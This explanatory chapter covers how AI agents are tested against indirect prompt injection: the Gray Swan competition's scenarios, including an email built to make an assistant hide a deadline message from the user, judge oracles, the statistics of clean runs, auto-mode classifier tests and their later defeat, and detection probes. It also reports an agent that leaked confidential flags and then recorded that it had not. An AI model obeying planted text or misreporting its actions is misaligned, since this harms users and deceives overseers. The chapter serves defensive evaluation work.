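In red-teaming, people take the attacker's role and try to make the system fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public red-teaming competition that the company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI and several AI developers. The competition had 464 participants and 41 scenarios, in which the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

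Each scenario fixes the user's task, the harmful action and where the attacker's text will appear, and the participant varies only that text. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the body of a marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack has to pass two checks. Code checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and an LLM scores whether the agent's final reply hides this from the user.

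The competition tested thirteen models, and participants broke all of them. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those in the automated search, but they measure something different, because the competition counts every attempt, including a beginner's first try, while the search refines its attacks before it counts a success.

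Even within the competition, the success rate depends on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the agent's responses, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. An attacker who can keep trying therefore has a better than 3.2% chance of succeeding at least once.

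Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. A supplier writing to the purchasing firm would know much less. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the researchers also note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a contest with more such people could have produced higher rates.

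The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and building the scenarios. Few firms could attract hundreds of volunteers to test one email assistant, but a firm can more cheaply reuse attacks from a competition. These make a good starting set for its own tests because some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

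The firm also can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Capability and robustness were only weakly related across the thirteen models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though highly capable, was the most vulnerable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) likewise reports that an earlier competition found minimal correlation between a model's robustness and its capability, size or compute.

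The published rates apply to models from 2025, most of which ran with extended reasoning switched off. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest against production agent harnesses, which are closer to what a firm deploys than a model in a prepared conversation.

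### How a tester decides whether a run passed

All these methods depend on the test oracle. If the oracle misses a leak, the agent passes the test however well the tester chose the inputs. There are three common types of oracle.

A check on the final state compares the simulated environment after the run with what it should contain. For the email assistant, code could confirm that the supplier's mock inbox contains a reply with no attachment. Such a check takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time, but it covers only what the tester thought to inspect. If the assistant also sent the contract to a third party, a check of the supplier's inbox would still pass. In the cyber evaluations, UK AISI learned of the unsanctioned actions only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading.

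A rule on trajectories checks every step of a run. The previous section's rule on attachments would catch a forbidden attachment at any step, but it would miss haulage rates typed into the reply. A tester could search the text for the exact figures, but the search would fail if the assistant rounded them or described them in words.

An LLM judge can recognise such a disclosure from the meaning of the text. It works best with narrow factual questions. Baek and colleagues, for example, asked their judge whether an email disclosed any API keys rather than whether it disclosed anything sensitive. They also gave the judge the agent's tool calls, which matters because agents can misreport what they did. One agent told a customer about the confidential risk flags on her account and then recorded that it had not revealed them.

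The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on a tenth of the runs. The two agreed on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement on whole runs can be lower because small error rates add up when a run has many criteria. In Singapore's sample, just 3 disagreements across 408 criteria reduced agreement on whole runs to 91.7%.

High agreement can also hide missed leaks. The agents met almost nine in ten of the safety criteria that applied, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with the humans most of the time. Korea's sample had 192 safety criteria, and the judge disagreed with the humans on nine. If about 24 of the 192 were real failures, in line with the overall results, the judge could in the worst case have missed more than a third of them. The firm should therefore measure separately how many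 known leaks its judge catches, by giving it some runs in which the assistant did send the contract.

Many of the disagreements were about interpretation. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge called this safe, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent never saw a secret it could leak. The human's reading is better for assurance, since a run that never exposes the agent to a risk is not evidence that the agent can resist it.

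LLM judges become less reliable when a search optimises against them. Nasr and colleagues warn that, because a judge is itself a model, an automated attack may find text that the judge wrongly scores as a success even though the agent is unaffected, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A judge that reads the whole trajectory might also miss a real leak, because it reads the attacker's text, which could influence its verdict.

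### Which tests would expose the email assistant's flaws?

Each method is suited to one of the email assistant's two behavioural flaws.

| Method | Obeys the planted sentence | Attaches the contract unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tasks without an attacker | No, because the emails contain no planted text | Yes, if the task needs the contract and the firm repeats the run often enough |
| Rewording in the style of TAI3 | No, for the same reason | Yes, and it looks for wordings that make the flaw more frequent |
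| Fixed attacks, as in AgentDojo | Only if the assistant falls for a wording in the set | Only by accident |
| Automated adaptive search | Probably, given enough queries and a reliable oracle | Only by accident |
| Human red-teaming | Probably, if skilled people take part | Only by accident |

A fixed test set of blunt commands could miss a request as polite as the planted sentence, but a person playing the supplier might well think of it. If the firm can do only a little adversarial testing, a sensible start would be to have its own purchasing staff spend a few hours writing emails as if they were dishonest suppliers.

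The "accidents" in the table can inflate the count of successful attacks. Suppose the firm plants the sentence in the supplier's email and the assistant attaches the contract in 6 of 50 runs. An oracle that checks only for the attachment counts all six as successful attacks. But the assistant might have attached the contract in some of those runs anyway, and the tool call would look the same. The firm can tell the two flaws apart by repeating the 50 runs with the planted sentence removed from the email. If the contract still goes out about as often, the planted sentence had little effect, and a defence against prompt injection would not fix the problem.

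## What does a clean test result show?

Suppose the purchasing firm rewrites the email assistant's prompt so that the model no longer attaches the haulage contract unasked. The firm then runs the assistant on 50 supplier emails, and no document goes out. If the flaw still appeared in 2% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs would be 0.98^50, or 36%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, though it does make much higher failure rates implausible.

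### The upper limit after zero failures

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives:

```
95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
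```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The firm would need 149 clean runs to rule out its original flaw, and about 3,000 to show that the assistant fails less than once in a thousand runs. If the true failure rate were above one in a thousand, fewer than one in twenty tests of 3,000 runs would come out clean. This limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero. If one run fails, the firm needs about 4,700 runs in total to show a rate below the same limit.

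The formula also assumes that the firm chose the number of runs in advance and kept every result. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2%, so a batch of 1,500 runs has a 5% chance of being clean. After each batch with a failure, the firm makes a small change that has no effect on the failure rate, discards the results and starts again. It has a 40% chance of getting a clean batch within ten attempts, and that batch would seem to show a rate below 0.2%.

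Leaks that the test oracle misses also raise the upper limit on the leak rate. If a judge catches only two thirds of leaks, 3,000 clean verdicts put the limit at 0.15% instead of 0.1%, because the judge would flag only 0.1% of tests when 0.15% leak.

### Claude Code's auto mode and 720 clean attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code subscription plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a prompt-injection test that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran for the company. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible and potentially harmful action, such as leaking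 sensitive data or committing fraud. Anthropic, which paid for the test, reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

For each model, treating the 720 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.42%. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent evidence about attacks in general, because a model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always turn out alike, the test contains only 72 independent results and the upper limit is 4.1%, about ten times higher.

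The limit of 0.42% applies only to the average success rate of these 72 attacks. It holds even if some attacks succeed more often than others, provided that repeated runs of the same scenario are independent.

The 4.1% limit applies to untried scenarios of the same kind. A scenario counts as broken if the attack succeeds in at least one of its ten runs. None of the 72 broke, so at most 4.1% of similar scenarios would break within ten runs. The success rate per attempt cannot exceed that share, so it is also at most 4.1%. This holds however alike the ten runs are, but only if the 72 scenarios are a random sample of such scenarios, which people who design attacks rarely produce.

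Statisticians often handle intermediate cases with a correlation, ρ, that measures how alike the runs within a scenario are. With ten runs per scenario, the effective number of runs is:

```
n_effective = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)
```

A ρ of 0.5 gives about 131 effective runs and a limit of 2.3%. The clean result can't be used to estimate ρ, because every run had the same outcome. If the purchasing firm can do 720 runs and wants to know about supplier emails in general, it will learn more from 720 different emails than from 72 emails run ten times each. Repeated runs are better for finding out whether one particular email sometimes causes a leak.

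Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) when the agent had full access and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. These successes make the clean result for Claude more informative because they show that the attacks could work on a current agent. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the success rate with it on may now differ.

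The test gives little evidence about what auto mode contributes, because most of the resistance came from the models. Even with the permission checks bypassed, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 under auto mode. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would still occur with the checks bypassed about a quarter of the time.

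The classifier missed more attacks in a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is not comparable with the zero, because Apollo measured the classifier alone on attacks built to defeat it, but it does show how much a result depends on the attacks in the test. Using unseen attacks also guarded against the common error of repairing a system until it passes a test and then counting the same test as evidence that it is safe.

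### Attackers who choose inputs outside the sample

Both limits assume that the next attack is drawn at random from the population that the 72 scenarios represent, but attackers don't choose attacks at random. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and used them unchanged on the newer ones. A real attacker can optimise attacks directly against the victim's model and classifier, as Nasr and colleagues did in their adaptive searches.

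Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher's new attack later succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the attack was not among the 72. Willison (2026) had already asked for more independent confirmation the day after Anthropic's announcement.

More runs of the same scenarios would not have solved the problem, because a low average leak rate places no useful limit on how often the worst input causes a leak. Even if fewer than one in a thousand supplier emails cause a leak on average, a few particular emails could cause one every time, and a dishonest supplier can send only those.

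The limit is more credible for the over-helpful attachment because no attacker is involved. The firm can run the assistant on a random sample of last year's supplier emails. If next year's emails are similar, a clean result on 3,000 sampled emails supports the claim that the assistant attaches documents unasked in less than 0.1% of cases. The sample would still not cover emails from new suppliers or about a new kind of contract.

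### Success in any try and success in every try

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, at least one success can be likely over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.42% and *k* = 1,000, this is about 98%. Since 0.42% is an upper limit, the true chance could be much lower, but 720 clean runs cannot rule out 98%. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.005%, which would take about 58,000 clean runs to show.

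Repeating an attack helps only if the outcome varies from run to run. Suppose 4% of planted sentences always work on the email assistant and the other 96% never do. If a sentence fails once, resending it a thousand times won't help, but trying a hundred different sentences gives the attacker a 98% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who doesn't know whether outcomes vary can both repeat and reword.

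The firm's interest is the reverse of the attacker's, because it needs every run to be safe. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, a benchmark for agent security, report a measure of this called pass^k beside the attack success rate. It estimates the chance that *k* runs of the same task all pass. If *c* of *n* test runs passed, the formula is:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
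```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose the assistant is safe in 9 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the one that failed, so pass^5 is 0.5. An assistant that is safe in 90% of test runs therefore has an estimated 50% chance of at least one leak in five runs. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power (0.9^5) gives 0.59 instead, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average, while the formula with combinations is unbiased.

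A high pass^k from a few clean runs can mislead. If all ten runs are safe, the formula gives a pass^5 of 1. But ten clean runs are compatible with an assistant that is safe only 74% of the time, and that assistant would get through five runs without a leak only 22% of the time. The formula also can't be used when *k* is larger than the number of runs.

Two assistants with the same average safety rate can also differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. If both are safe in 90% of runs, one might leak in a tenth of the runs on every task, while the other always leaks on one task in ten and never on the rest. Over five runs of each task, the first would leak at least once on about 41% of the tasks and the second on 10%. The second assistant's flaw is easier to find and repair, since one run of an affected task exposes it.

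DUMA-Bench also illustrates the problem of clustered runs. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of trials when the agent worked alone and in 41.1% when a simulated user took part. Aleksandrov and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to conclude that the difference is statistically significant, but the test treats all 1,960 trials in each setting as independent. The benchmark has only 35 tasks, so many trials repeat the same task, and the test can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

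A defence should have to succeed in every try, but requiring the same of an attack makes the attack look weaker than it is. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. They count a jailbreak as successful only if a judge finds a harmful response in all *k* evaluations. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For one attack method, PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

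They attribute this drop to inconsistent judging. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, each rate stayed the same for every *k*. Their measure is therefore a good test of whether a judge's verdicts are stable, although some of their comparisons used only ten prompts. It would be a poor measure of the purchasing firm's risk, because a planted sentence that works in one run out of ten does not meet the requirement, but the supplier still receives the contract in that run.

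### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A count of failures doesn't measure how close each clean run came to failing. The firm might run two assistants once on each of 1,000 emails and see no leak from either. One assistant may have had almost no chance of leaking on any email, while the other had a 5% chance on a few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

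The forecast starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. For some behaviours, software can calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, even if the behaviour never appears. The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes this growth. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that it approaches the shape called a Gumbel distribution once they convert each probability *p* into a score:

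```
score = −log(−log p)
log(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b
```

They fit the straight line in the second formula to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the firm calculates the probability of an unrequested attachment for each of 1,000 emails. One email in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The straight line implies that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of emails grows tenfold. Here it falls from 6.9 to 4.6, two thirds of its previous value. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 emails, bring it to about 2.05, which corresponds to a probability of 13%. The firm should then expect the worst of those emails to produce an unrequested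 attachment in about one run in eight, although it may have seen none in its test.

In their main experiments, the researchers used an LLM to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on much larger sets. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

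| What they forecast | Highest ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been off by much more. The direction of an error matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false confidence. The new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

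Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 or more outputs per query and checked each for a keyword. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast how often a model with different system prompts would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

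The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt their queries to the model, so the forecasts, like the limits for auto mode, don't cover attackers who do. The straight line is also fitted to ten data points, and a test may be too small to include the kind of query that causes the worst failures. They simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries and expect the method to extend to billions, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

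The firm may also be unable to get the token probabilities that the calculation needs, because many hosted models do not provide them. It could estimate each probability by running every email many times, but an email that never produces an attachment would have an estimate of zero and therefore no score. After a completely clean test, the firm would have no scores to fit the line to. In their own sampling experiment, the researchers increased the number of outputs from 100 to 500 for substances with fewer than ten usable queries.

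### Comparing two versions

After an update, the firm may want to know only whether the assistant has become worse. Suppose that, in 50 runs each, the old version had no failures and the new version had two. If the versions were equally safe, two failures would both fall on the new one about a quarter of the time. The new version would need five failures against none for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

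Small changes in a low rate take many runs to detect. Suppose the old version leaks in 1% of runs and the new one in 3%. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of runs per version is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.01)²  ≈  770
```

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. If the firm tests only for a rise, 1.64 replaces 1.96 and about 600 runs are enough. The firm can reuse its stored results for the old version as long as the test emails and the harness stay the same. The 770 runs should be spread over many emails, for the reason that applied to the 72 scenarios.

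*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes testing software for LLM agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". The tester sets a minimum pass rate, and the software calculates a 95% confidence interval around the observed rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a minimum of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but a pass after 200, when the lower end of the interval is just above 85%. When the software is used to decide whether to release an update, a person makes the decision if the verdict is inconclusive.

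The third verdict is useful for security because it stops a short clean test from counting as a pass. With a minimum of 99.9%, AgentAssay would return "inconclusive" for a perfect record of fewer than about 3,840 runs. The earlier calculation required only 3,000 because it didn't use a two-sided interval, as AgentAssay does.

To compare versions, AgentAssay reports a failure if the drop in the pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, δ. The second condition prevents alarms over trivial changes, but it also limits the test's power. When the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the test will detect the drop only about 50% of the time, however many runs the firm does. This contradicts Bhardwaj's statement that, with enough runs, the test detects a true drop of δ with the chosen power, such as 80% or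 90%. A firm that wants to detect a rise in leaks from 1% to 3% should therefore set δ well below two percentage points.

### AgentAssay's claimed savings

Much of the paper is about cost. Bhardwaj calculates that each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 scenarios run 100 times each at $5 to $15 per run. He claims AgentAssay reduces this cost by a factor of 5 to 20 with the same statistical guarantees, and by up to 100% in some cases. The techniques behind these savings help less with rare security failures than these numbers suggest.

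One technique, sequential testing, checks the evidence after each run and stops as soon as it is strong enough. The paper reports 78% fewer runs in its experiments. Its worked example tests whether an agent's pass rate is 90% or has dropped to 80%. The test needs 109 runs if the number is fixed in advance. With early stopping, it needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. However, the paper's own formulas give about 190 runs for the fixed test and about 54 for the sequential test in both cases. Early stopping does save runs here, but the worked example is not a reliable guide to how many.

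For a rare leak, early stopping mostly helps when the assistant leaks too often. Several leaks in quick succession would end the test early, but each clean run adds very little evidence. Suppose the firm wants to decide whether its assistant leaks in 0.1% of runs or 0.01%, with a 5% chance of error either way. A sequential test needs about 3,270 clean runs in a row to pass the assistant.

Another technique summarises each run as a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers that includes how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. It then tests whether the fingerprints of two versions differ. According to Bhardwaj, this detected changes with 86% power where pass-or-fail results detected none. But the difference it detects may be harmless, and it may miss a serious leak that barely alters the fingerprint. For example, the email assistant searches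 the files and sends one message whether or not it attaches the contract. The fingerprint counts tool calls but leaves out their arguments, so it would not record the attachment.

The software can also run fewer tests on stable agents, meaning those whose fingerprints vary little. The recommended number is 15 to 25 runs. Even if all 25 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%.

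The 100% saving comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. This can reveal an unnoticed past violation at almost no cost. It can't show how a new version behaves, and comparing versions still requires running the new one, according to the paper. The experiments used 7,605 runs at a total cost of $227, or about three cents each, so the tasks were much smaller than the ones that motivate the paper.

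AgentAssay also claims that, under certain conditions, a pass verdict implies (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfaction of a behavioural contract. The symbols are the same as in the definition from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, but two of them have different meanings.

| Symbol | *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* | AgentAssay |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Minimum probability that a session meets the requirements on hard and soft constraints | Minimum share of observations that satisfy the contract |
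| δ | How far compliance with soft constraints may fall before it counts as a lapse | Upper limit on a measure of drift in the agent's behaviour |
| *k* | Number of steps within which the agent must recover from a lapse | Number of consecutive observations to examine |

A pass verdict depends only on how many runs an evaluator accepted. If the evaluator checks every step of a session for violations of the hard constraints, a pass supports the claim that the assistant keeps to them with probability at least *p*. For *p* = 0.95, 73 clean sessions are enough. A pass provides no evidence about recovery, because the evaluator doesn't check whether a draft missing a signature gained one within two steps. The evaluator doesn't measure drift either, so a pass doesn't show that the assistant meets AgentAssay's version of the definition. The firm would have to test those parts of the contract separately.

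## Can the model itself be verified or inspected?

Evidence from inside the model can strengthen tests of an agent's outputs but can't yet replace them. A mathematical proof about the network would cover every input in a chosen set, including those that no tester tried. But current proof methods only handle networks far smaller than an LLM and properties much simpler than the purchasing firm's rule on documents. Classifiers that use a model's internal state work on large models, but they detect only that the model has processed an injected instruction, not whether it will follow it.

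### Proofs about a neural network

Neural-network verification needs a network, a bounded set of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that set. In the standard example, the network labels images, and the property is that small changes to an image never change its label:

```
for every x' with |x'_i − x_i| ≤ r at every pixel i:   label(x') = label(x)
```

Here `x` is one particular image and `r` is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

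Many verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every output the network could produce from the allowed inputs. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If not, the range may be too wide, because the calculation treats the inputs to each neuron as independent when they often vary together. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

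*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in an annual contest between verification tools. One of the largest networks is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The contest also includes two transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, but they have only two or three layers and label small images with about 60% accuracy. The property to be verified for these transformers allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255. Another network in the contest, which classifies sentences, has about 4,000 parameters.

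Some of the properties go beyond resistance to small changes. One is that a controller stabilises a simplified model of a drone from every starting state in a region. Another is that a network's plan for a power grid never breaks the grid's physical limits by more than a set amount. These problems indicate what the field is attempting, not what it has proved, because contestants and outside research groups proposed them and a tool can run out of time on any of them.

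*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two main proof techniques, SMT solving and abstract interpretation, so far apply only to small networks. An LLM with 8 billion parameters is 58 times the size of VGG-16. The paper predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

### Why "never obeys the supplier's text" is hard to prove

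Larger verifiers alone would not let the firm prove that its assistant never obeys a supplier's text, partly because the set of inputs to check is hard to define. For images, a numerical limit on the change to each pixel defines a meaningful set, since a slightly altered photograph of a lorry still shows a lorry. But changing one word of an email can reverse its meaning, and two emails with no words in common can make the same request. The firm could instead try to check every email of up to 100 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^500 of them, including honest requests that the assistant should act on. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning.

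The property is no easier to write down. A network outputs a probability for each possible next token, whereas "obeys" describes a series of tool calls, each of which adds text to the prompt. Whether attaching the contract counts as obeying the supplier also depends on what the manager asked for.

A narrower claim would fit the required form. The firm could take one email, list ten synonyms for each of ten words, and require that the model leave the attachment list empty for every combination. That gives ten billion emails, too many to test individually, so a proof would provide assurance that tests can't. The proof would still not cover a supplier who asked for the contract in a way outside those combinations.

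Even a finished proof might not apply exactly to the running system. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one software version and platform to decide whether borderline counterexamples were valid. The rounding in a hosted LLM can change with server load, so a property proved with a very small margin could fail in practice.

### A theorem about misbehaviour under prompting

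The lack of a proof that the assistant is safe doesn't show that a harmful email exists. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such a text must exist if the model meets certain conditions. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

```
P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊
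```

The weight α is the share of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. A scoring function gives every sentence a value from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has three conditions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- Sentences from P₋ have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before them.
- The two components remain distinguishable. Each new sentence drawn from P₋ must, on average, raise the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋ by more than a fixed amount, β.

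Under these conditions, for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is:

```
(1/β) × [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]
```

The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. Text typical of P₋ makes it more likely that the rest of the document also comes from P₋, so the model continues in the same way. Suppose log(1/α) is 20, which makes α about two in a billion, and β is 10. After two sentences from P₋, the two components are about equally likely, and after a third, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of P₋. Both assumed values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. By the rule from the previous section, the firm would need about 1.5 billion clean runs to rule out a failure rate of α, yet three sentences could bring out the behaviour.

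Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original, which became disagreeable too. The fitted values predicted that the original would switch after about three sentences, close to what they observed. The copy was only a stand-in for P₋, since nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model.

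### How far does the theorem apply to agents?

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only if the model contains a component that keeps behaving badly and that text can make dominant. They summarise the result more broadly, as covering any behaviour with a finite probability. But suppose the email assistant attached the contract in one run out of fifty, whatever it read. The behaviour would have a non-zero probability, but no email could make it more frequent, so the theorem would not apply.

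The scoring function is also hard to apply to agents. It assigns a value to a sentence by itself, but the tool call that attaches the haulage contract is good if the manager asked for it and bad otherwise. The theorem therefore fits behaviour that is bad in any context, such as abuse, better than it fits a breach of one firm's rules.

An attacker also controls only part of an agent's prompt. Under additional conditions, a second theorem covers prompts in which a fixed set of good instructions comes before the attacker's text. The length of attacker text that guarantees success then grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. With the values measured for Llama 2, 20 sentences of instructions would add about 36 sentences to the sufficient length at a 90% chance of success. The attacker may need far fewer, because the theorem gives a sufficient length, not the shortest one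 that works. In the experiment, Llama's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

The harness also marks the supplier's email as the result of a tool call, and developers may have trained the model to give such text less weight. The theorem guarantees that some string works, but the supplier may be unable to place it in the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a supplier can make the assistant send the contract. It does plausibly explain why a behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary tests can become common under adaptive attack. It applies only to the model's outputs, so it doesn't rule out a harness that refuses the resulting call.

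### Probes for injected instructions

An operator who can't rule out harmful emails in advance could look for signs of them while the model runs. Each layer of an LLM produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token of text. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

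In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used probes to detect when outside text diverts a model from the user's task, which they call task drift. They recorded the model's activations at the last token twice, once after it had read only the user's request and again after it had also read the outside text. They subtracted the first activations from the second and trained a probe on the differences, using examples with and without an inserted instruction. The inserted instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test set included jailbreaks and malicious requests.

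On six models, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen text with an injection higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a harder set that included long documents, other languages and synthetic emails, one probe scored 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised this to 0.989. The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the inserted instruction.

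*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents that make many tool calls. The researchers tested eight models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGG-16. They read the activations just before each of the agent's turns and labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were not in the training data. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer of each model that scored best on the same test.

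The probes also detected attacks that an automated search had refined until the agent obeyed them. The model's activations can therefore contain a clear sign of the injection even when the model follows it. When the probe flagged an injection, Dong and colleagues' software began the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero for one model and from 47.2% to 2.9% for another.

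### What the probes respond to

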